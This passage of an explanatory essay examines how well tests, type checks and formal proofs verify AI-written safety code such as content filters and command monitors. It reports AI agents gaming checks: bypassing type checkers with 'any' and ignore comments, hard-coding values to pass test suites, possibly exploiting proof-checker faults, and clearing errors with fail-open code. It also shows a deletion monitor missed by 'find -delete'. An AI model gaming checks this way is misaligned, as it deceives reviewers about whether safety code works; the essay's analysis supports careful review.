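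Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the various kinds of coverage rose and fell together almost perfectly, and suggested that developers use the simplest. For AI-written tests, the kinds agreed less, and branch coverage tracked bugs found more closely than statement coverage did. A reviewer who sees a single coverage figure for AI-written tests would therefore want to know which kind it is.

The study covers only Java code and only bugs that developers noticed and fixed. The models received one method at a time with its immediate surroundings, under a single prompt. A coding agent that can read the whole project, run its tests and revise them might produce a different pattern. The models, which include Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 and are older than most of those in Leith's comparison. Some may have been trained on the developers' tests, although Zhao and colleagues note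 that the models wrote quite different tests for the faulty and corrected versions, which suggests they weren't just reproducing tests from training.

### One suite for code that may be wrong

The last row of the table matters most for safety tooling. In all three comparisons, when the models wrote tests from faulty code, coverage was a poor guide to whether the tests exposed the fault. A test that treats the bug as correct behavior, as happened with `StringUtils`, raises coverage just as much as one that detects it.

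Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate mutation scores for the faulty code, because mutation testing needs a suite that passes on the current program. A test that exposes an existing bug fails on that program, so whoever runs the tool has to remove it first. For `is_safe`, that would mean deleting a test that requires `False` when the judge crashes and keeping `test_judge_crash`, which requires `True`. The mutation score would then leave out the only test that exposes the defect.

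These results suggest, though Zhao and colleagues don't draw this inference, that these measures are least informative for a reviewer of safety code. The reviewer typically has one test suite, often written by one model, and wants to know whether the program is wrong now. The strong correlations apply when the program is known to be correct and the question is which of several models writes the best tests for it.

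The inference could be too pessimistic for programs that are mostly correct. If a strong model writes a filter with few mistakes, the main risk may be that a later change breaks it, and then coverage and mutation scores are more informative. But a reviewer can't assume the filter is correct, because that is what they are checking.

Zhao and colleagues recommend testing models directly on how well they expose bugs in faulty code. They also warn against reading much into how many generated tests compile and pass. In their view, that number shows how little of the model's output was wasted, which is a matter of cost.

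### Inputs and branches that AI-written tests skip

A single percentage also doesn't show which tests are missing. For example, a Java function might begin by checking whether a piece of text is null (absent altogether) or empty. One test with empty text and one with ordinary text cover both outcomes of this check, so branch coverage is 100%. But neither test tries null, which may be the input that crashes the program.

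Shi and colleagues designed three measures to reveal such gaps and applied them to the 14,320 results from the experiment that produced the placeholder tests. That experiment used GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.6-flash and two smaller models. After they removed placeholders and tests that didn't compile or run cleanly, 72.1% of the results remained.

Shi and colleagues' first measure is the share of selected values that the tests supply for each input of a function, averaged over the inputs. The selected values include the unusual ones that the input's type allows, such as zero and negative values for a number, or null and empty for text. If the code compares an input with 5, they also include values below, at and above 5. A value counts only if a test supplies it for that particular input, so the call `f(-1, 0)` covers a negative value for the first input and zero for the second.

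The tests used both `true` and `false` in over 93% of applicable cases, but null in only 34.8%, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. Shi and colleagues suggest that models tend to use values that appear in the code or are spelled out by the type, and to miss others. The tests for `is_safe` have a similar gap, since they all use the same ordinary text and none tries an empty reply.

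These percentages aren't shares of missed bugs, because some functions may never receive null in use, and testing them with null then has little value. The analysis couldn't work out the value of 29.3% of the test inputs, for instance when a test calculated an input in several steps, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

The second measure covers the paths through a function. Shi and colleagues changed one construct at a time and checked whether the tests detected the change. They forced each `if` condition to be always true and then always false, giving half a point for each change detected. They also emptied each `catch` block and removed each statement that deliberately raises an error. A change counted as detected only if an assertion failed. If the altered program only crashed, the change did not count, because the crash might have been accidental.

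On this scale, deliberate errors averaged 0.475 and `if` conditions 0.448. The `default` part of a `switch` statement, which handles any value the programmer didn't list, averaged 0.312. The `catch` blocks scored lowest, at 0.100. The same tests scored 0.445 on these blocks in PIT, but PIT made mutants for fewer than half of them and may have reached the easier ones.

The 0.100 figure probably exaggerates the problem a little, since some `catch` blocks only write a line to a log, which few people would test for. A low score here is still worrying for safety tools, because the code that handles a broken judge or a missing reply often determines whether they fail open.

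The third measure concerns the oracle. Shi and colleagues changed the value that a function returns, or the kind of error it raises, and checked whether an assertion failed. They counted only changes in code that the tests had reached. The tests did much better on this measure, detecting 84.2% of the changes to returned values and 62.5% of the changes to errors. The main exception was returned objects with several parts. When the function returned the right kind of object with the wrong contents, the tests detected the change in only 53 of 163 cases, often because they checked little more than that the object existed.

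So when these tests reach a piece of code, they usually check its result, at least against what the code does now. The bigger gap is in the situations they never set up, and feedback can narrow part of that gap. GPT-5.4's tests tried null in 33% of cases when it worked from the function alone, and in 69% when it first planned its tests and then saw which mutants had survived. With the same help, its score for error-handling blocks was still only 0.13, perhaps because testing such a block usually requires making another component fail on purpose.

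Shi and colleagues also had two of the models write tests for 700 simple functions, and negative and empty inputs were again among the least tested. This comparison doesn't cover error handling, because none of the simple functions had a `catch` block. Shi and colleagues didn't score human-written tests, but they cite earlier work in which people also concentrated on ordinary inputs and neglected errors, so these gaps may be no worse than those in human suites.

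## What a strict type check rules out and what it leaves open

AI-written tests seldom make another component fail. But a type checker works from the declarations in the code, so it checks error-handling code as well as the ordinary path without anyone having to set up a failure.

### A missing limit and a wrong limit

The function below decides whether to block a reply, with a separate limit for each category of harm.

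```python
LIMITS: dict[str, float] = {"insults": 0.5, "weapons": 0.5}

def is_blocked(category: str, score: float) -> bool:
    limit = LIMITS.get(category)
    return score >= limit
```

In Python, `get` returns `None` if the dictionary has no entry for the category, so `limit` is either a `float` or `None`. Mypy rejects the last line because Python can't compare a number with `None`. Without the type check, tests for insults and weapons would all pass, but the function would crash when called with a category that isn't in the dictionary, such as self-harm.

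Suppose the company's policy is to block anything about weapons that scores 0.05 or more, but the author left out a zero and wrote 0.5. As with a wrong threshold in `is_safe`, mypy reports no error, because the correct number is in the policy, which mypy doesn't check.

Even the error that mypy catches can be fixed in an unsafe way. To clear it, the author has to decide what happens when a category has no limit. mypy accepts both `return True`, which blocks the reply, and `return False`, which shows it. An agent trying only to clear the error could choose either. If it chooses `False`, it replaces a crash that somebody would have noticed with a filter that fails open.

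A clean check also depends on the declarations being true when the program runs, and Python doesn't enforce them. *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (Magalhães, Petrillo and Montandon, 2026) gives the example of a function that declares two pieces of text as its inputs and prints them joined together. A type checker reports an error if the function is called with the numbers 1 and 2, but Python runs the call and prints 3. This matters most for data from outside the program. If the code declares that a judge model's score is a `float` and the judge sends the text "0.9", the type checker can't detect the mismatch. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, has similar gaps by design, so even a fully typed program can hold values that don't match their declared types.

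### Ways round the checker

Python's type checkers treat the type `Any` as compatible with every other type. In *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type*, Nsofor and Greenman (2025) show a function that declares its input as `Any`, treats it as a class and adds a method to it. The type checker reports no error if the function is called with the number 11, but the program crashes when it runs. They write that a program that passes the check without `Any` is made of parts that fit together, but if it uses `Any`, the parts may not fit.

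A programmer can write `Any` in a declaration, or the project's settings can apply it to code without declarations. A `# type: ignore` comment switches off the errors on a line, and a cast such as `cast(float, x)` makes the checker treat `x` as a `float` without checking that it is one. With either one, `is_blocked` would pass even mypy's strict mode and still crash on self-harm. TypeScript's equivalents are `any`, the cast `as`, an exclamation mark that makes the checker assume a value isn't missing, and comments such as `@ts-expect-error`.

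A reviewer can count most of these by searching the code for `Any`, `cast(` and `type: ignore`, then checking the settings file for folders that the type check skips. The search misses every `Any` that isn't written in the code. Nsofor and Greenman counted 28,478 occurrences of `Any` in 221 Python projects that use mypy, or about 129 per project. When they extracted the annotations with one of mypy's utilities, 318,564 lines contained `Any`, many only because mypy assumes it for a method argument with no declared type. mypy can also report how many expressions in each file have the type `Any`, including those where `Any` isn't written.

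These were popular projects by human programmers, so a high count doesn't prove carelessness. In 6,831 places, the programmers had used `Any` for the values in a dictionary, often because an ordinary dictionary type doesn't let them specify that "price" holds a number and "name" holds text. Bogner and Merkel's *To Type or Not to Type* (2022) found that TypeScript projects with less `any` had better code quality by several measures but not significantly fewer bug fixes. A reviewer can probably learn more from where each `Any` is than from the total. One on the judge's reply could matter more than 50 in the code that draws a chart, because it could affect every decision a filter makes and the chart code affects none.

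### How many real bugs a type check catches

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, found that two type checkers, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow, each caught 15% of a sample of 400 JavaScript bugs. The sample came from 398 projects and was drawn at random from bugs that developers had fixed on GitHub. For each bug, they went back to the code just before the fix, spent up to ten minutes adding types around the faulty lines, and ran both checkers. In their example, a program adds 3 and "0". JavaScript turns the 3 into text and prints "30", but once the function declares that it takes numbers, both checkers report the call as an error.

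*An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with mypy on bugs from 210 Python projects. Mypy caught 11% of all the defects in the sample and 15% of the corrective defects, in which the program did something wrong. The defect it caught most often was a mishandled `None`, as in `is_blocked`. In one project, which tracks the history of brain-imaging files, a database search returned `None` when it found nothing, and the next function tried to read the result as a dictionary.

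mypy regularly missed bugs whose repair meant changing a value or adding or removing code. Unfortunately, that describes the faults that have come up most often in this discussion of safety tools. The weapons limit needs a new value, and so does the crash branch of `is_safe`.

Both studies report their 15% as a lower bound. The bugs had already survived testing and review, and type checks probably catch a larger share of the mistakes that programmers correct before anyone else sees the code. But the researchers had the advantage of knowing where each bug was and how the developers had fixed it. Gao and colleagues reply that developers who used types throughout would already have had most of the declarations in place.

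Without type annotations, a type checker catches much less. *The Power of Types* (Chen, Hernández López and colleagues, 2024) studied variable misuse, in which a programmer writes the name of the wrong variable. Of 2,343 real Python bugs of this kind, the checker pytype found 4.95% in code without annotations, mostly uses of names that the program had never defined. After the researchers annotated a sample of 200 buggy functions by hand, pytype's share in that sample rose from 1.5% to 15%, and mypy caught 18%, or 36 bugs. False alarms were few, and mypy's rate works out to about five in 200 correct functions.

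Other samples give very different numbers. Nsofor and Greenman cite a study of 40 Python bugs in which three checkers caught 35% without annotations and 72% with them. Oh and Oh (2024), in *Towards Effective Static Type-Error Detection for Python*, collected 68 bugs, all type errors. The existing tools together found 16, and their new tool found 34. Gao and colleagues' 15% is the best estimate for an ordinary bug in an ordinary project, because they drew their sample at random from a very large population.

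That estimate may be too high for types that an agent adds to its own finished program. Chen and colleagues annotated the repaired version of each function and then put the bug back, so their types described what the code should do. An agent usually has only the code it has just written. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which a model adds types and revises them in response to mypy's errors until mypy passes. The model is instructed to make "reasonable assumptions" where a type is ambiguous. If a function returns `None` by mistake, the model can declare `None` as a valid return value. Such a type is like a test that copies its expected result from the program, although the mistake may still show up wherever other code needs a value other than `None`.

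### What still goes wrong in typed programs

In *From Logic to Toolchains*, Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner (2026) sorted 633 bugs from 16 open-source TypeScript projects by kind.

| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and configuration | 172 | Settings leave out files that the program needs |
| Misuse of a library or internal function | 88 | Arguments in the wrong order |
| User interface | 76 | A click doesn't update the page |
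| Type errors | 75 | `as any` bypasses a check |
| Logic | 59 | `>` in place of `<` |
| Faults in tests | 57 | A test fails at random |
| Missing cases | 52 | No code for a newly added option |
| Missing features | 24 | An advertised function does nothing |
| Timing and events | 21 | Two operations finish in the wrong order |
| Error handling | 5 | No code to catch an error |
| Crashes | 4 | A call on a missing value |

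Tang and colleagues found almost no crashes of the kind that types are good at preventing. Comparing this with older studies of JavaScript, they conclude that types have reduced such failures. The comparison is loose because the older studies sorted bugs differently. Type errors still make up 12% of the bugs, often because someone had used `any` or an unsafe cast.

The proportions depend a good deal on which projects were chosen. Tang and colleagues took roughly 40 bugs from each project, and two projects supplied 72 of the 172 configuration bugs. A small language model did much of the sorting, and people checked the doubtful cases.

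The five error-handling bugs are the most interesting for safety tools. Tang and colleagues include overly broad error handling in this category, and the `except` line in `is_safe` is an example. Such bugs may be rare, but this study, like Leith's experiment with undone fixes, could only count bugs that somebody had noticed.

### Type errors in AI-written code

Type checks catch a large share of the mistakes that stop AI-written code from compiling. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) found that 94% of the compile errors in TypeScript code from several models were type errors. The other 6% were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

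Mündler and colleagues then made type errors nearly impossible. A language model writes a program one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and their system rejected any token after which the program could no longer be completed with correct types. In one example, a model was passing a number called `num` to a function that takes text. Without the system, the model passed the number unchanged and the program didn't compile. The system forced it to convert the number to text first.

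This more than halved compile errors, but the share of programs that were correct rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms. If 60 programs in 100 were correct before, about 62 or 63 would be correct afterwards. The gain was small partly because most programs compiled anyway, and partly because a program can have correct types and still do the wrong thing.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) is a replication that got worse results when the system restricted the models' output. For the strongest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, 82.3% of programs on one benchmark were correct when it wrote freely and 72.3% when it was restricted. The system covers only part of TypeScript, so it rejected some valid programs and pushed the models into odd code that they often failed to finish. The result therefore doesn't show that types are harmful. Correctness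 improved when Biagiola and colleagues enforced only syntax, with a tool that covered all of the language's syntax.

Their figures for unrestricted output are more useful to a reviewer. Of Qwen's programs, 98.1% passed the TypeScript compiler, but at least 15 in every 100 compiled and still failed the benchmark's tests. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, 91.8% compiled and 35.7% were correct, so over half compiled but were wrong. All these models are old and small by current standards. A current agent would produce fewer wrong programs, but it would also run the compiler and fix the errors, so nearly everything it delivered would compile, including the wrong programs.

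### A clean check for $25

A clean type check used to be uncommon. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Python 3 Types in the Wild* (2022) summarises a study in which only 15% of 2,678 Python repositories passed mypy, although some of the failures may have been false alarms. Magalhães and colleagues found type hints in 91% of popular Python libraries, but half of the libraries had them on no more than 13.6% of their variables, inputs and results. Adding the rest by hand is slow, but according to *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026), general-purpose coding assistants can now add type hints better than specialised tools, with up to 84% accuracy.

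*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes a tool that runs ten Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents at once to add types to old JavaScript code. On two company repositories with 81,000 lines in total, the type checker initially found 633 errors. The agents cleared all of them in 20 minutes for $25, a job that had previously taken an experienced developer a full working day.

The agents got the code to pass the strict check partly by inserting 409 comments that tell the checker to expect an error on the next line. Pohle counts 383 as necessary and 26 as avoidable. Some mark real bugs for a person to look at, and others mark working code that TypeScript can't describe. The agents had little choice, because Pohle had forbidden them to change what the program does. After every edit, the tool compared the compiled program with the original and alerted the agent to any difference.

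Leaving the program's behavior unchanged is a sensible precaution with old business software, but it also means that the type check went from 633 errors to none while every original bug remained. The clean result doesn't show this, though comments in the code list the suspected bugs. Pohle has so far tried only the most basic level of checking. The strict level will probably cost more because it often requires changes to the code itself.

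*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compares how often AI agents and people bypass the type checker. It covers 545 pull requests by agents and 269 by people, all of which changed types in TypeScript projects. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, nine times the human average of 0.24. They also used more casts and more non-null assertions (`!`), which make the checker treat a value as present.

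The ninefold figure needs some caution because it is per pull request, not per line. The agents used more of nearly every advanced type feature, good or bad, so they may simply have written more typed code. The amount of `any` also varied so much between pull requests that a minority of them probably account for much of the average. GitHub Copilot removed more `any` than it added, while Cursor added about two and a half for each one it removed. The data predate the agents of 2026. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize getting code to compile over sound types, which fits the data, but they didn't examine the reasons for individual uses of `any`.

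### Rules written as types

The case for types is still good. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) argues that subtle errors are easier to miss when developers haven't written every line by hand, and that types help catch them. An agent can raise the test count with placeholder tests, but it can't satisfy a type checker in quite the same way, because each declaration has to agree with every use of the value in the program. The nearest equivalent to an empty test is an `Any` or an ignore comment, which a reviewer can search for.

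Types become more valuable when the author uses them to state a rule. A `bool` has room for only two answers, so a filter that returns one must call a reply safe or unsafe even when the judge has crashed. A type with three values gives the third situation a name:

```python
from enum import Enum

class Verdict(Enum):
    SAFE = "safe"
    UNSAFE = "unsafe"
    UNKNOWN = "unknown"

def may_show(verdict: Verdict) -> bool:
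    match verdict:
        case Verdict.SAFE:
            return True
        case Verdict.UNSAFE:
            return False
        case Verdict.UNKNOWN:
            return False
```

If the author forgets the `UNKNOWN` case, mypy reports that the function can end without returning a `bool`. If a colleague later adds a fourth verdict, mypy reports the same problem until someone handles it. This could prevent some of the missing cases that Tang and colleagues found, but only if the author lists the cases one by one. A final catch-all, `case _: return True`, would pass mypy but show every reply with an unknown verdict.

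The three-valued type makes the author face the decision, but the author can still get it wrong by writing `return True` under `UNKNOWN`. A stricter design takes the decision away:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class ScoredReply:
    text: str
    score: float

def show(reply: ScoredReply) -> None:
    if reply.score < 0.5:
        print(reply.text)
```

If `show` is the only function that sends anything to the user, the program can't show a reply that the judge has not scored. After a crash there is no score, and mypy rejects any attempt by the error-handling code to pass the plain text to `show`. Mypy enforces this rule on every path, including those that no test reaches.

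*LACUNA* (2026) applies the same idea to code that a model writes while a program is running. The programmer leaves a hole in the program and declares the type of value that belongs there, and the model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks that code against the declared type and the surrounding program before any of it runs. If the declared type is `ScoredReply`, the compiler rejects code that produces plain text.

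A programmer can still get around the rule by inventing a score. `ScoredReply(text, 0.0)` in the error-handling code passes the type check and shows the reply. Some languages let the programmer allow only the function that calls the judge to create such a value, but Python doesn't enforce this. Even so, the programmer now has to write down a score that the judge never gave, which is much easier to spot in a review than `return True`.

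## Bugs found in formally verified software

The `ScoredReply` type lets a type checker enforce one rule on every path through a program. Formal verification does the same for almost any rule someone can state mathematically. The author writes the rule as a theorem about the program and supplies a proof, and a proof checker checks every step. If this avoided the problems of tests and types, a reviewer could ask for a proof and stop worrying about who or what wrote the code.

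### What a proof covers

The code below defines `is_safe` in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. To keep it short, the code represents the judge's score as a whole number from 0 to 100 and a crash as `none`.

```lean
def isSafe : Option Nat → Bool
  | none => true
  | some s => decide (s < 50)

theorem high_blocked (s : Nat) (h : 50 ≤ s) :
    isSafe (some s) = false := by simp [isSafe, h]

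theorem crash_shown : isSafe none = true := rfl
```

In each theorem, the part after `:=` is the proof, and Lean accepts both. `high_blocked` proves that the filter blocks every score of 50 or more, whereas a test checks one score at a time. `crash_shown` proves that the defect exists. An author who derived the theorem from the code would write `crash_shown`, just as `test_judge_crash` came from copying the code's answer, while one who started from the requirement would write `isSafe none = false`, which nobody could prove in Lean until the function was fixed.

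A proof therefore shows that a program meets a specification, which may itself be wrong. The proof is also about the program as Lean's logic defines it, while a computer runs machine code that a compiler made from that program. The running program is guaranteed to meet the specification only if the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime (supporting code that reserves memory and reads files), the operating system and the processor all work correctly.

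Other parts of the program may have no theorem. `high_blocked` doesn't cover the code that extracts a number from the judge's reply, or whether the judge's score was sensible. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) calls the line between proved code and code that people trust without a proof the "verification boundary".

### lean-zip

A great many programs use zlib, a compression library written in C. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean as lean-zip. The work took about 660 Claude Code sessions over two months, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes the procedure in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems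 about it. With shortened names, the main one is:

```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The proof shows that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. According to De Moura, Claude chose the size limit for convenience because it was large enough to finish the proof, and a human engineer would probably have removed it.

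Two functions that each returned their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem, so on its own it doesn't show that lean-zip compresses anything. The evidence that lean-zip handles real zlib files comes from other sources, including the old test suite.

In April 2026 the researcher Kiran Gopinathan tried to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Gopinathan gave the code to a Claude agent after removing the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs.

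One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip allocated that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program checks this first. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part of lean-zip.

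The other bug was in the Lean runtime, so it affected other Lean programs too. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. If a file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to 23. The program then tried to read the file's contents into a 23-byte space and overwrote the memory beyond it. Lean's release notes (2026) record a fix on 14 April, after which the same request produces an out-of-memory error.

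Several commenters in the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026) called the title clickbait because the proved part had no bugs. Weissenbacher (2026) made the same objection elsewhere. They are right about the theorem, since Gopinathan found no data that lean-zip failed to restore. But another commenter pointed out that the theorem covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself. An attacker sends the decompressor a file made some other way, and the theorem guarantees nothing about such files.

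The clean result for the application code is also weaker evidence for the proofs than one might expect from 105 million runs. The fuzzers mainly looked for memory errors, and Lean's design prevents most of those in any program, even one without theorems. The fuzzers also found no memory errors originating in the archive code, which had no theorems.

### De Moura's case for proof

De Moura argues that AI now writes code faster than people can review it, and that proof is the only check that can keep up. Code can be overfitted to any fixed set of tests. For example, he says a C compiler written by Claude agents contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite. Tests also miss errors when they share a wrong assumption with the code, whereas attempting a proof forces the author to state the assumption. The old objection to proof was that it took too much work, and AI is removing that objection.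 In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026), he reports that ten agents built a small programming language with 52 proved theorems in a weekend, while he wrote none of the code.

When proofs are easy to produce, counting them has the same problem as counting tests. If agents can produce 52 theorems in a weekend, the number of theorems is no longer much of a sign of care, and some of them could be like `crash_shown`. A reviewer has to read what each theorem states. This is still far less work than reading a large test suite, because a three-line statement can cover an enormous number of inputs and the reviewer doesn't need to follow the proof.

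However, many important requirements for safety tooling have no mathematical statement. An author could prove that a chatbot never shows an unscored reply, but not that the judge recognises harmful text, because harmful text has no formal definition. De Moura partly accepts this, writing that a specification for an AI safety monitor "encodes values, not just logic", and that making it public at least lets people inspect those values.

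He also writes that a proof can't be gamed, but events later in 2026 showed that this depends on the proof checker. In July a repository appeared with a forged Lean proof, by Ramana Kumar, that the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, is false. The proof exploited a fault in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step, so Lean accepted it and listed no unproved assumptions. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the same fault to prove that 0 = 1.

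Independent checkers are supposed to catch such forgeries, but one called nanoda accepted this one too. Lean fixed its kernel on 28 July in version 4.32.2. According to the notes on that version (2026), nanoda had a separate, unrelated fault, and Kumar exploited both in the same proof. The notes for the August release (2026) list four more faults that could have let false proofs through. Brossard quotes de Moura as expecting more forgeries because AI models are very good at finding ways to exploit such faults.

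Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different trick, which relied on the compiler. When a program asked for one byte at an extremely distant position in a piece of text, Lean's logic defined the answer as empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. These two answers contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The trick works only if the proof uses an option that treats the output of compiled code as evidence. Lean lists that option as an extra assumption when a user checks the proof's assumptions, so a careful reader would have seen it.

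An honest author is very unlikely to trigger one of these faults by accident, so the faults give little reason to doubt lean-zip's theorem. They matter more when an agent is told only to make the checker accept a proof, which puts it in much the same position as an agent told to make every test pass.

### libcrux

Cryspen, a company in Paris, developed libcrux, a library of encryption and signature code written in Rust. The library's package page calls it "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", although Cryspen's *Security Policy* on the same page describes it as a pre-release. In June 2026 Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a separate company (*Announcing CE Labs*, Cryspen, 2026), and has since renamed itself pereq.

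In November 2025 the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux generated different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. Some processors lack an instruction that the library uses, and the substitute routine for them, which nobody had verified, passed the wrong arguments.

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) revisited the incident on 5 February and reported four more faults in libcrux and a related library. It added a fifth in March. In the most serious, a message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library reused numbers that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read messages. In the fifth, a verified decryption routine correctly returned an error for a malformed message, but the unverified code around it crashed on the error. The code for handling the error properly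 was present but commented out.

A week later, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's co-founder, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that verified libraries still have bugs, mostly in the unverified code around the proved parts. He says the faulty substitute routine was his own mistake, on a path that his test machines never used. His other example is HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found errors in a small amount of unverified C code. He writes that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux, and he invites people to look for some.

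Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reports three bugs. All three concern ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key. ML-KEM is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

- The specification used the wrong rounding constant when decompressing numbers. In one setting, zero decompressed to 832 instead of 0.
- The specification for encryption left out a conversion step, so it added numbers in two incompatible representations.
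- A lemma (a minor theorem used in a larger proof) stated that certain 12-bit values, which can be as high as 4,095, always fit in a single bit.

None of the three bugs gave users a wrong result, because the program was correct in the first two cases and the third was a false lemma in a proof. The bugs went uncaught because Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant proofs by default without checking them. Yet the status page showed "yes" under correctness for the module with the false lemma.

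Trying to complete the proofs would have exposed the two specification errors, because the program and the specification disagreed and a proof that they matched would have failed. Symbolic Software is therefore mistaken, for these two errors, to argue that complete proofs would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition. The fault was in skipping the check and reporting it as done. Bhargavan's sentence about verified code was false only if "verified code" includes specifications and proofs that nobody had run, but the status page was wrong either way.

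Symbolic Software is a cryptography consultancy that sells audits and formal verification, so it benefits when a competitor is embarrassed, and its posts are hostile in tone. But its technical claims are easy to check because it gives files, line numbers and counterexamples. It later reported faults in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, including a security check that never took effect because of a wrong constant. Cryspen fixed two of the faults in March and credited the finder, according to Symbolic Software (2026). flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", meaning the public warnings about the faults.

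Kobeissi, of Symbolic Software, counts 13 faults in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography. But the two projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

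libcrux's proofs also assume that the Rust code was translated correctly into F\*, the language of the proof checker. The proofs are about the translated copy, and Symbolic Software (2026) describes 35 translation steps that nobody has verified. Bhargavan also lists the translator among the things users have to trust.

### Where the faults lay

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months examining three formally verified research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer (the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk) or in the libraries and runtime beneath it. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools.

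One of the 11 closely resembles the defect in `is_safe`. When a server restarted and couldn't open its saved data, perhaps because too many files were open, it treated the data as nonexistent and answered requests as if earlier operations had never happened. Similarly, two of the tool bugs could make a verifier approve incorrect programs.

| Fault | Position relative to the proof | Did the public description state this limit? | What found it |
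|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip: crash on a false file size | Outside, in code without a theorem | Not in de Moura's article | An AI agent with fuzzers |
| Lean runtime: memory overflow | Outside, in code that the proof assumes is correct | Not in de Moura's article | An AI agent with fuzzers |
| libcrux: different keys on different processors | Outside, in an unverified routine | Not in the tagline, though Bhargavan says the repository lists what is proved | An engineer using another platform |
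| libcrux: two specifications and a lemma | Inside the specifications and proofs | No; the status page claimed proofs that the build skipped | A rival firm reading the specifications |
| Three distributed systems: 16 bugs | In connecting code, specifications and tools | One team added a note about a gap after hearing of it | Researchers reading and testing the code |

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers agree, and found none. Protocols of this kind are known to be hard to program, and mature unverified systems had many such bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result suggests that proof works very well on the code it covers. Most of the bugs they found were in the connecting code, which typically ran to only a few hundred lines. The system with the least unverified code had no bugs in its connecting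 code.

A specification can also be correct but too weak. One of the systems, IronFleet, correctly ignored repeated requests, so a payment sent twice would go through only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require it. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and didn't consider the feature part of what they had promised.

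Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool that looks for such gaps by disabling pieces of a program and checking whether the proof still passes. This is mutation testing applied to a specification. If `high_blocked` were the only theorem about `isSafe`, the proof would still pass after changing the crash branch from `true` to `false`, showing the author that the specification doesn't cover what happens when the judge crashes.

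## How safety tools can fail while their tests pass

A proof about `is_safe` can't show that the judge's scores are right, and most safety tools have a similar gap between what the code does and what the tool is for. Here is a small monitor, with its tests, that is meant to warn somebody when an AI agent deletes files:

```python
def deletes_files(command: str) -> bool:
    return command.startswith("rm ")

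def test_delete() -> None:
    assert deletes_files("rm -r results") is True

def test_list() -> None:
    assert deletes_files("ls results") is False
```

On Linux, `rm` deletes files and `ls` lists them. The author meant the monitor to flag commands that begin with `rm`, and it does. It passes both tests and the strict type check. But it doesn't flag `find results -delete`, which removes the same folder, or `sudo rm -r results`, which does the deletion with an administrator's rights.

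Unit tests check, one small piece of a program at a time, whether the code does what its author meant. How well a monitor detects file deletion depends on facts outside the code, such as how many ways there are to delete a file and which of them agents use. An author who forgot about `find` when writing the function will probably forget it when writing the tests. To measure detection, someone has to collect file-deleting commands from a source other than the function and count how many the monitor flags.

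### Why misses go unnoticed

A spelling checker can also pass its tests and still miss errors, but readers see the misspelt words. When a safety tool misses a deletion or a harmful reply to a stranger, nobody complains, and harmful cases are so rare that the misses are hard to find even for someone looking for them.

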